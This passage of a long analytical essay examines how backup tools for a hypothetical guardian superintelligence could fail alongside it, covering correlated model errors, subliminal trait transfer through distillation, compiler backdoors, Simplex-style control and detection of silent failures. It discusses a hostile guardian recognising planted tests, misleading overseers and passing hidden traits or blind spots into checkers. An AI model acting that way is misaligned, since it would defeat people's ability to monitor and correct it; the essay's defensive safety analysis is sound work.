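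Majority voting raised the average reliability from 0.88 for one solution to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Nogueira and colleagues found that teams of three achieved 43% of the gain that voting would have brought if the solutions had failed independently, and teams of five achieved 44%. This implies that five independent solutions would have reached a reliability of about 0.95. When all the solutions came from the same model, the fraction fell to about a quarter. Mixing programming languages helped slightly, and varying the prompts made almost no difference. Someone who wants a backup that fails differently should therefore start with a different model, because putting the same model in a different setting achieves little.

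Nogueira and colleagues also conclude that failures overlap more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. That would weaken a fallback layer in the hardest cases, which matter most. Their overlap score rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases, but the score grows with the number of tests as well as with the correlation, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. The extra tests could explain much of the rise.

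### The same wrong answers

Researchers can use multiple-choice questions to check whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford University. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%.

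Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points on Helm. A shared architecture added about 8 points on the Hugging Face questions. But these effects are small compared with the agreement that remains between models from different companies. In one case, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Buying the guardian and the tools from different companies would therefore not be enough to make them fail separately.

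More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two good models agree often just by being right. Two independent models that each get 90% of questions right will agree on at least 81% of them. The measure is

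similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what one would expect of two independent models with the same accuracies. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions showed only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to account for the trend.

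The two studies don't independently confirm the trend, because Goel and colleagues took their data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used. But Kim and colleagues also found the trend on Helm and in a smaller test in which models rated job applicants. All of these models are now far behind the best.

The same is true of the three models that Spiro (2026) tested in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro asked them for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about world events whose outcomes were already known. Forecasting is closer to a guardian's work than solving contest problems is. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.771, so averaging the three forecasts reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Some answers had probably leaked into the models' training data, but removing the suspicious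 questions left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.781.

The figure still overstates how alike the models are. Spiro measures error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters independently put the chance of a war at 20% and the war happens, both are wrong by 80 points in the same direction, however sensible their reasoning. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events that nobody could have foreseen. A better comparison is with the correlation among human forecasters, which Spiro, citing earlier research, puts at 0.1 to 0.3. If that range holds for questions like these, the models are much more alike than people are. The human crowd on the same forecasting site was also more accurate than any of the three models, with a mean squared error of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, though the models saw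 only the question and some background. Human judgement may therefore add more diversity to a fallback layer than another model would.

The problem persists in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper gives no chance baseline for this figure, so it isn't directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues. When the researchers grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, the strongest ones clustered together regardless of who had built them.

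At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer about 98.7% of the time. So even if a varied collection of tools almost always contains the right answer, it is useful only if people can tell which tool to believe.

### Are weaker models more independent?

If strong models make increasingly similar mistakes, a weaker backup might have an advantage, because its errors would overlap less with the guardian's. The regression that Kim and colleagues fitted can be used to check this roughly. Here, a strong model is one whose accuracy is one standard deviation above the average, and a weak model is one standard deviation below. For two models from different companies, and with different architectures where the data include architecture, the regression predicts the following rates of agreement when both are wrong.

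| Pair | Hugging Face (chance: 13%) | Helm (chance: 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 45% | 74% |
| One strong, one weak | 38% | 58% |
| Two weak models | 39% | 52% |

A strong model shares fewer wrong answers with a weak model than with another strong one, but still far more than chance would produce. A study of contest problems by Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The pair with the least overlap was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a score of 0.80, while the most correlated pairs consisted of weak models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 at 2.40. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that stronger models avoid the simple errors that weak ones have in common. The results may differ because the first measure counts identical wrong answers and the second counts failures on the same test, or because the tasks differ. Either way, it would be rash to assume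 that weak models generally fail more independently.

Even where weak models' errors are more independent, the models are wrong more often, and independence can make up for that only up to a point. In the test of Colombian law, Command R was wrong on 42% of the questions and GPT-5.4 on 14%. If Command R were the backup for Gemini 3.1 Pro and their errors were completely independent, it would still be wrong on 42% of the questions that Gemini missed. GPT-5.4 would be just as good a backup even if it were three times as likely to fail on those questions as on average. Planners should therefore choose the tools with the lowest failure rate on the demands that the main system fails to meet, and value a low correlation only if it lowers that rate.

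Only one of these studies comes close to measuring this rate for a stronger model and a weaker one. Goel and colleagues paired four small models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with three larger ones, of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks. After training on correct answers, the larger models answered an average of 86.3% of test questions correctly, and the smaller ones 79.2%. The researchers estimate that the pairs could have reached 89.2% by making full use of what both models knew. This ceiling appears to count a question as solved when either model gets it right. If so, the smaller models were right on about a fifth of the questions that the larger ones missed (2.9 of 13.7 percentage points). If the models' errors had been independent, the share would have been 79%.

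That is uncomfortably close to the 17% of the guardian's misses that the tools caught in the invented example. The figure may be too pessimistic, because both models in each pair learned the same tasks from correct answers, and any question with a mistaken answer key would count as a shared failure. But the two models were also close in ability, which could make the figure too optimistic. The larger models had only a few times as many parameters and were about 7 percentage points more accurate, whereas a guardian would presumably be much further ahead of the tools.

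Nobody knows what effect a wider gap in capability would have. A guardian might solve everything that weaker systems can solve and fail only on threats beyond them, so the tools would catch almost none of its misses. Or it might reason so differently from its predecessors that it sometimes makes strange mistakes a simple system would avoid, and the tools would catch more than current experiments suggest. I find the first more plausible for inherently hard threats, such as a weapon designed to leave no trace, and the second for misreadings of instructions. But this is a guess, and no experiment on two present-day models can settle it.

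Testing whether a guardian and its backups fail independently would be difficult even if a guardian existed. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. Joint failures would be even rarer than individual ones, so testers would need an enormous number of trials to see any. The experiments above could measure overlap because the systems failed often enough for researchers to count the failures.

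### A vote is different from a backup

Much of this evidence is about voting, in which several systems of similar standing answer every question. A fallback layer instead waits until the guardian fails and then acts alone. In a team of three, two good programs can overrule a bad one, which explains most of the improvement that Ron and colleagues report. These gains do not apply to a single backup, because no other programs can overrule its mistakes. Its value depends on how well it performs when it takes over. A fallback layer could include several tools that vote among themselves, but they would need to differ from one another as well as from the guardian.

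Weaker tools should also not be able to outvote a working guardian. When Manrique and colleagues let all 15 models vote, the majority was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. There were enough weaker models to outvote the best one when it was right.

How much correlated errors matter depends on how the guardian fails. In an outage, they hardly matter because the tools then face ordinary threats. When the guardian misses a threat, the tools' value as a backup depends on how often both systems fail, even if they fail in different ways, such as by choosing two different wrong vaccines.

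Identical wrong answers do the most harm when the guardian's judgement is mistaken. People would hope to discover the error when the tools disagree with the guardian, but the tools won't disagree if they make the same mistake. A weaker checker also raises false alarms. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader gave more accurate models lower marks than they deserved, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A fallback tool that checked a much more capable guardian would probably do this often, and its operators might learn to ignore it.

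Some older systems stop when their programs disagree, so nobody has to decide which program is right. Knight and Leveson describe railway signalling in Sweden that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. A lasting disagreement disconnected the system, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Both designs work because stopping is safe. If people switched off a guardian whenever the tools disagreed with it, they would have only the tools to deal with every current threat, so someone would have to judge which system was mistaken before acting.

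## How the tools can come to depend on the guardian

Tools that start out separate from the guardian may not stay separate. If a guardian superintelligence were as useful as its advocates hope, it would probably write much of the world's text and software, design computer chips and help to run power grids. The people who maintain the fallback tools would buy their supplies from this economy. Any purchase could unintentionally introduce one of the guardian's mistakes into the tools, or make them stop working when the guardian does.

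A mild version of this problem already exists. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines software projects in which related AI models write the code, defend it and search it for flaws. These models have things in common, such as training data, ancestry and surrounding software, which Ghanem calls their "shared generative substrate". He points out that two organisations with separate managers and budgets can meet the usual standard for independent checking even if both license the same model. His claim that builders, defenders and testers all fail together is still a hypothesis, because researchers have so far measured only pairs. But his point about organisations seems right, and it means that checking a fallback layer's independence requires tracing its whole supply chain, including the suppliers' suppliers.

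### Training data

The guardian's output could enter the tools' training data through distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another. Distillation is a cheap way to improve a small model, and the guardian would be the best model available to distill from. Developers who refused to distill from it would still collect public text that it had written.

Filtering out anything suspicious may not be enough. In 2025, the AI researcher Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study the following year. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a fresh copy of the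 model on the rest. When they ask this copy for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before, although the new training data contained only numbers.

Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that had started from different weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They argue that when teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's tends to make the student more like the teacher in other ways too. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), Chauhan and Shah also found that a very small student network trained only on random noise learned to recognise handwritten digits as its teacher did, but only if the two had the same starting weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues tried to pass on a liking for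 cats, dogs or tigers between the models OLMo and Qwen, in both directions. In four of the six tests the preference ended up weaker than before training, and in the other two it rose by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

Developers cannot rely on giving the tools their own starting weights as the only protection, because the condition does not always hold. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than any student in a control group. The last column gives the typical gain among the students they counted.

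| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Separate starting weights therefore greatly reduce the transfer but do not rule it out. One student in the third row still gained 61 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students' general language ability declined, so a practical project might see less transfer.

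The protection was weaker still when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. A preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. Much of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. When Tang and colleagues left those names out of the training, the transfer dropped sharply, and between one small model and a larger one it almost disappeared. Developers of fallback tools could avoid this route by never letting a guardian score the tools' output word by word.

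Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, and that it usually disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. Tang and colleagues, however, adjusted all the weights and still found a transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that transfer is much weaker between different models. It also reports that a constraint on training can suppress hidden traits without harming performance, but the constraint relies on a probe inside the model, so developers would presumably have to know which trait to look for.

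A small trial might not reveal a trait that a guardian passes on through training data. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 40,000. With few examples, a teacher that favoured tigers might produce a student that favoured lions. With 40,000, the student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal rose more than its preference for any other in 14 of 16 cases, compared with 2 of 16 with 1,000. They also tested a teacher with malicious instructions, using filters to remove any explicit sign of malice from its examples. Human judges rated 3.3% of answers as unsafe from an ordinary control student, 11.7% from a student trained on 10,000 of the malicious teacher's examples and 38% from one trained on 40,000. Some transfer also occurred between model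 families. An auditor who tested a model trained on a few thousand of a guardian's documents and found it harmless could therefore be wrong about a model trained on millions.

The traits in these experiments were mostly preferences for animals and plants. Inheriting a blind spot, such as a habit of treating one kind of laboratory as safe, would harm a backup more, but it is unclear whether blind spots spread in the same way. It would be safer to train the tools on text from before the guardian's launch and on new measurements from instruments that people control. A telescope image or a virus's genetic sequence would be safer than the guardian's summary of it, provided the guardian did not run the telescope or the sequencer.

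### Starting weights and training methods

Training a model from scratch costs far more than adapting an existing one, so developers of specialised tools usually start from someone else's general model. Once a guardian was helping to build general models, nearly all the good ones might be based on its work. To make a tool without the guardian's influence, developers would have to train from random weights or start from an archived model whose ancestry they can trace back to before the guardian's launch.

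The experiments on shared errors showed that coming from a different company is weak evidence that a model is independent. As another example, Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models from several vendors. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. He thinks shared public training data explains much of this.

The methods that make a model safe can also fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven such methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Another replaces the people with an AI that follows written principles, and a third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are relatively cheap and fit the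 way companies now train models. Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions threaten all three. For example, each could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to share its trainers' aims, or if judging an answer turned out to be no easier than producing one.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It also has at least one inconsistency. Their table lists iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, but they write in the text that both may affect it. In that method a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains those AIs on the results. Still, Dung and Mai find the fewest shared weaknesses in methods that companies avoid because the resulting models cost more or perform worse. One is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals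 in the world. If people trained the guardian by the usual methods, they could use one of these less common methods for the fallback tools. The tools don't have to win customers, so their builders could accept a loss of performance that a company would not.

### Software that builds other software

A model needs a lot of ordinary software to run, and AI already writes a large share of new code in some places. Anthropic, Claude's developer, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and an AI developer presumably uses AI more than most firms do. With a guardian available, people might write very little of the world's code.

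Reading the code before using it would catch some problems but not all of them, as Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Compilers are programs that translate code people can read into instructions a machine can execute. Thompson described a compiler altered to add a secret password whenever it translated the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's own code would notice this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then delete both from the readable code. Every new compiler built with the old one would still contain them, and would still add the password to any login program it translated.

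A guardian that maintained the world's compilers could pass a flaw into the tools in the same way. It would not have to be hostile, because a subtle error can spread through a compiler as easily as deliberate sabotage.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later developed a check called diverse double-compiling. People take the readable code of a compiler they suspect and translate it with a second, unrelated compiler, which gives them a new working compiler. They then use the new compiler to translate the same code again. If the suspect compiler is faithful to its readable code, the result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. The second compiler may have other faults, as long as it does not contain the same trick. The builders of a fallback layer could therefore keep a few old compilers, written before the guardian existed, and use them to check new ones. This is one of the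 easiest protections to set up. It only shows that a compiler matches its readable code, so people still have to read that code for errors.

There is no equally good check for an AI model. Training resembles compiling in that a program turns data into weights, and a second team could repeat the process on different equipment. But even a perfect match would show only that the weights came from the stated data. It would not reveal hidden preferences like those in the number experiments, which were in the data itself. For small programs, mathematical proof is a stronger check, but it also depends on the supply chain. Ghanem's example is seL4, an operating-system core that engineers proved to match its specification. The proof assumes that the compiler, hardware and start-up code behave correctly.

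### Chips, cloud and power

A guardian might design chips and run the factories that make them, and people cannot easily inspect the billions of parts in a finished chip. The builders of the fallback layer could buy their computers before the launch and store plenty of spares. Old chips would limit the size of the models, but this matters less for tools that are meant to be weak. The builders could buy later computers from several manufacturers. Staff could then run the same calculation on different chips and investigate any disagreement, although this would miss a fault that every manufacturer had copied from the same guardian-made design.

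As the invented example of outages illustrated, tools that share the guardian's data centres or electricity lose most of their value as a backup. An incident in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether systems share such a weakness.

On the morning of 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at about the same time. Walker (2026) noted that day, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down together. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. It fixed the error 34 minutes later, but ChatGPT afterwards had a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem whose effects ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported an outage at its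 computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours. It also apologised to "impacted compute partners", so other organisations had been relying on the same site.

These explanations sound unrelated, and no company has confirmed a common cause. But none published a detailed account, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or came from a dependency hidden from outsiders. The incident shows that customers who bought from two or three rivals could lose them all on the same morning without ever learning why, though it can't prove that rival AI services share hidden weaknesses.

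Cursor, a programming tool that can use models from several companies, had this trouble and blamed its disruption on the problems at Grok and Claude. One outage can also cause another without any shared equipment, if users of the failed service crowd onto the next one. Nobody has shown that this happened on 3 September, but the builders of a fallback layer should expect it, because everyone would want the tools as soon as the guardian stopped.

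When an AI model that runs on somebody else's computers fails, its customers can do little except wait. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the analyst Johnny Yu points out that they can save their prompts and past results but cannot restart the model. The operators of fallback tools therefore need to hold the models' weights and run them on machines they own, with their own electricity supply. A second analyst, Todd Thiemann, says a company must also recover its passwords, access keys and identity services. A tool with its own generator would still be useless if its staff had to log in through a service that the guardian ran.

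### Updates and tests

Every update exposes the tools to the whole supply chain again. A software patch might contain the guardian's code, and new training data might contain its text. Operators could carry updates in by hand on storage devices and try them on a spare copy first. They should also keep many earlier versions, because a problem may go unnoticed for years. Thiemann warns that after somebody has poisoned a system's data, restoring the most recent backup may bring the poisoned data back. If a guardian became hostile at some unknown date, operators would need a copy from before that date, so an older copy would be the safer choice.

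The tools could also come to depend on the guardian if it ran the tests that decide whether an update is good. It would be the obvious choice, since it would know more than anyone about the threats the tools have to meet. But tools chosen for their agreement with the guardian would be the most likely to share its mistakes. Ghanem cites evidence that language models recognise their own output and score it more favourably than people do. He recommends checks that do not rely on a model's judgement, such as programs that detect particular faults by fixed rules. People can judge whether the tests measure the right thing, but he warns that their judgement stops being independent if they see the machine's verdict first.

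His measure of dependence could help operators check updates for contamination. For a model that writes code and another that checks it, he divides the rate at which the checker misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted by others. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently, and a higher ratio means that they tend to miss the same things. Applied to the guardian and its tools in the invented example, the ratio is about 4, because the tools fail on about 83% of the threats that the guardian misses and 21% of all threats. That ratio came entirely from some threats being harder than others, so a high ratio alone doesn't show contamination. A rise after an update would be more informative, particularly if the test used the same threats. Operators would need records of the guardian's real mistakes to calculate the ratio, and they might have very few.

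### Frozen tools or updated tools

If the builders freeze the tools when the guardian launches, nothing the guardian makes later can change them. But open-weight models already trail the best closed ones, and a frozen model would fall further behind every month. After ten years, it would have no information about recent software, new laboratory methods or the weapons those methods make possible. If the builders keep updating the tools, the tools stay useful but gradually absorb the guardian's data, code and approach to problems.

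The invented example gives a rough idea of how much ageing is tolerable. Suppose that updated tools still stop 79% of ordinary threats, but half of the guardian's outages now disable them too, so they catch about 35% of all the guardian's failures. Frozen tools with no shared outages would do as well if they stopped only 45% of the ordinary threats during an outage and none of the threats that the guardian had missed. The tools could therefore lose a good deal of their ability before freezing them became the worse choice. Real tools might lose it quickly for threats that exploit common software, because the flaws in that software change, and hardly at all for asteroids, whose orbits follow fixed laws.

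Updating the tools creates two kinds of dependence on the guardian. They may inherit its blind spots if they learn from its text, and they will share its outages if they run on its network. A tool can have the first kind of dependence without the second. If it was trained on plenty of guardian-made data but has its own computers and electricity, it would still work during an outage and would be much more useful than an old tool. The same tool might repeat the guardian's mistakes when the guardian's judgement is wrong, and nobody should trust it at all if the guardian is hostile.

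I think this is a good reason to keep both updated and frozen tools. Operators would use the updated tools in an outage, and the frozen ones to check the guardian's judgement or when anything it had made was suspect. They would then have to know which kind of failure had occurred before choosing a tool.

Operators can also keep a model's weights frozen and give it current information when they use it, for example by having it read recent medical reports during an epidemic. If some of that material turned out to be false or manipulated, they could remove it and start again from the same weights, which is much easier than removing something a model learned in training. A frozen model can still be misled by what it reads, and it may not understand a field that has changed completely. But if a hostile guardian wanted their help, frozen tools would meet most of the conditions under which Drexler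 expects collusion between AI systems to be fragile. These conditions, which he describes in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, include fixed models, different histories and few channels of communication.

### Archives, separate teams and rebuilding

Builders can keep the tools separate over a long period in several ways. The table's judgements of their downsides are rough, since nobody has yet used these methods for a guardian's backup.

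| Arrangement | Cost | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline archive of models, data, compilers and manuals | Low: storage, spare machines and regular trials | A copy that later tampering and outages cannot reach | The contents age, and any original flaws remain |
| Separate development team | High: staff, computers and suppliers for as long as the guardian exists | Up-to-date tools, and people who know how to repair them | Data, chips and ideas that the team shares with everyone else |
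| Periodic rebuilding from archived materials | High at each rebuild, mainly for computing | A fresh start without the dependencies that have built up | Anything wrong in the archive or in the new data added to it |

The archive should come first, because it is cheap and the other two rely on it. Without data and compilers from before the launch, a separate team would have to start with materials that the guardian might have influenced, and any such influence would carry over into the rebuild. The archive also needs regular testing, because storage media decay and files are useless without a working machine that can read them.

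A separate team costs the most over time and would be the hardest to keep separate from the guardian. The guardian could do the team's work faster, and sooner or later somebody would ask it for help with a difficult bug. A rule against this would be hard to enforce if the guardian was built into every office program. But unlike an archive, a team provides people who understand the tools. They would also start developing a replacement if the guardian never came back.

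Rebuilding the tools from archived materials is most useful for exposing dependencies that nobody has noticed, such as a step that needs a website, licence or supplier that now belongs to the guardian's economy. It is much better to discover these in a rehearsal than in an emergency. Frequent rebuilding would be expensive, so a sensible compromise might be to build a small model every year and a full one every five or ten years.

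### Distilling tools from a stronger system

Drexler's report *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) proposed almost the opposite approach, in which a powerful AI helps to make the limited ones. It considers a scenario where AI systems have learned to improve other AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, and people are going to use them anyway. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest complete description of something.

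In his scheme, people ask the powerful system for the smallest system that can still learn well enough to pass a wide range of tests, rather than for a smarter successor. Facts about the world take up space, and a good learner can acquire them later, so the shrinking process should throw them away. This leaves a very able learner that knows almost nothing. People then use materials they have checked to teach separate copies of it a narrow subject each, such as aircraft design without any politics or geography. A second round of shrinking removes whatever each specialist doesn't need. The specialists can also restart from the same fixed state for every task, so they don't accumulate knowledge between tasks.

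Drexler wants to keep the ability to learn and discard the rest, whereas the distillation in the cat experiments trains a student to copy its teacher's output. If Drexler's approach worked, people could have tools that were superhuman at one job and had almost no other knowledge, which would suit a fallback layer very well.

One objection is that an untrustworthy system might hide its plans inside parts that the small learner needs, where nobody could find or remove them. Drexler replies that the shrinking process would build new, compact parts that do the same work, and that nobody needs to understand a complicated structure to discard it. A detailed plan for acting in the world also needs many facts about the world, which the process removes.

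The reply is fairly persuasive for a long and detailed plan, but less so for a simple bias, which may take up very little space. It is weaker still for a blind spot, because making a system smaller will not restore what is missing. The reply also depends on the powerful system doing the shrinking honestly. Drexler assumes that it will, either because systems learn to improve one another before they become dangerous agents or because people can restart from an earlier, harmless version. He also acknowledges that his techniques can't guarantee safety by themselves, since people could combine safe specialists into a dangerous whole.

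As a way to build a guardian's backup, the method would therefore be most useful before the guardian is put in charge. Developers could distil the learners from an early version of the guardian, check the material used to teach them and store the resulting specialists offline. Those tools would work well in an outage if they had their own computers and electricity. But they would be unreliable for judging the guardian's mistakes, because the way they learn would come from an early version of it.

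## Noticing the failure and handing control to people

Even fallback tools with their own computers, data and power help only if people use them. People have to detect that the guardian has failed and decide to switch to the tools. They must then start the tools, get an accurate picture of the situation and act. If engineers later repair the guardian, people also need a way to return control to it.

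The threat may grow during every step before the tools act. Suppose it doubles in size every week and the handover takes four weeks. It will double four times, so the tools can contain it only if it starts at no more than a sixteenth of the maximum size they can handle. If people cut the handover to one week, the threat can start at up to half of that maximum. In this example, the faster handover helps as much as making the tools eight times stronger.

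### The Simplex architecture

In engineering, the Simplex architecture lets a complex controller run a machine when nobody can prove that the controller is safe. The complex controller stays in charge only while a simple, trusted one could still rescue the machine. The computer scientist Lui Sha calls this principle "using simplicity to control complexity".

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates this kind of backup with a program that sorts a list. A fast, unverified program does the sorting, and a slow, verified one is kept in reserve. A small verified component lets the fast program move items but not add, change or delete them, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

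This works because it is easy to check whether a list is in order. Often nobody can tell whether a command to an aircraft or a power plant is correct, so Simplex checks what state the command would lead to. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) defines the "recoverable region" as the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Switching logic monitors the complex controller and transfers control to the simple one when the system is about to leave that region.

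In one of their examples, a value x must stay between −3 and 8. To add some invented numbers, suppose x is rising by one unit a second and the simple controller needs two seconds to stop the rise. The switch to that controller then has to happen by the time x reaches 6. At 7 the machine is still within its safety limits, but the controller can no longer stop x from passing 8.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is complex and was new with that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 rules that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

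The same rule would require a guardian, long before anything went wrong, to keep the world in a condition that people with weaker tools could manage. For example, it could not let countries close their infectious disease laboratories just because it expected to stop every epidemic itself, and it could not permit a technology that only a superintelligence could control.

### No known safe state

Most of what makes Simplex reliable is missing from a guardian's work. Most importantly, a guardian has no known safe state. Switching it off, unlike stopping a train, leaves in place every threat it was guarding against.

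The recoverable region also has no measurable boundary. An aircraft has instruments for its speed and height, and equations that predict its motion, but nobody has a complete list of the quantities that determine whether people could still contain a threat. An opponent is hiding some of these, such as the progress of a secret weapons laboratory.

The boundary is hard to find even for machines. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that no general method can decide which states a system of this kind will reach. Verification tools therefore use conservative estimates that make the region too small, so the switching logic takes over more often than necessary. The researchers propose checking after a switch whether the simple controller could have handled the state ahead, and enlarging the region if it could. The operators of a fallback layer could review their own false alarms in the same way,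 but would have far fewer switches to learn from.

The simple controller must also be trustworthy. Maderbacher and colleagues criticise earlier papers for assuming that this controller has been verified, since the safety guarantee fails if it hasn't. Fallback tools that include language models could not meet that standard, as the discussion of perfect backups explained. Sha also requires that faults in the complex part can never corrupt the simple part or the switching software. This is realistic for two programs on separate hardware, but much less so for a hostile superintelligence, which could mislead the people who decide when to switch.

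### Visible and silent failures

The newsletter Tech Trenches distinguishes three ways commercial AI services fail their customers: the service returns an error, someone withdraws it, or it keeps answering but the answers get worse. A guardian could fail in all three ways, and worsening answers would be by far the hardest to notice.

A guardian's silence is easy to detect. The guardian could send a signal every minute, and a simple device could raise an alarm when several in a row failed to arrive. An open refusal or an official withdrawal is just as easy to detect, although the stated reason may be wrong. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI's programming service Codex mistakenly returned "too many requests" errors to customers for about fifty minutes because its own limiter had broken, so software that relied on the stated reason would have kept waiting.

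A system can fail while appearing to work normally. Tech Trenches reports that a routing fault at Anthropic in 2025 sent requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of them in the worst hour. Customers received worse answers but no error messages. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, and the company learned of it from its users.

People might not notice that a guardian had failed until it was too late, because a year in which it stops every threat looks much like a year in which no threat arises. If serious threats arise about once a year and the guardian silently loses its ability to stop them, people who judge it by results will wait a year on average for the first sign of failure, which could be the catastrophe itself.

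They could instead plant harmless test threats, much as airports hide fake weapons in luggage to test their screeners. If a fault affects 16% of cases, 18 tests have about a 95% chance of revealing it. On Amazon's cloud service, the same routing fault affected at most 0.18% of requests, and about 1,660 tests would be needed for the same chance of finding a fault that rare. The tests can only cover threats that people have imagined, and a guardian might recognise the tests and handle them with special care.

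Disagreement between the guardian and the tools could also serve as an alarm, although it would miss any mistake they share. Tech Trenches searched for but found nobody who uses disagreement between models as a live alarm and has published its false alarm rate.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms matter because silent failures are presumably rare. Suppose a guardian fails silently once in ten years, and a monitor that checks it every day catches 90% of real failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days. Over ten years, the monitor would raise about 36.5 false alarms and 0.9 genuine ones, so only about one alarm in 42 would be genuine.

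In the invented example used earlier, the tools fail on about 21% of ordinary demands and a running guardian on 0.06%, so each day people use the tools because of a false alarm lets through about a fifth of that day's threats. If we assume that a silently failed guardian stops nothing, a justified switch stops 79% of the threats on every day that the failure would otherwise have stayed hidden. With 36.5 false alarms for every 0.9 genuine ones, switching at every alarm is worthwhile only if a silent failure would otherwise stay hidden for more than about 11 times as long as people need to clear a false alarm.

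If people can clear a false alarm in a day, the bar is low, since a silent failure could easily last longer than 11 days. If they need a month, the failure would have to stay hidden for most of a year to meet the bar, and the tools would be in charge for about three of the ten years. Investigating quickly therefore matters as much as having a sensitive monitor.

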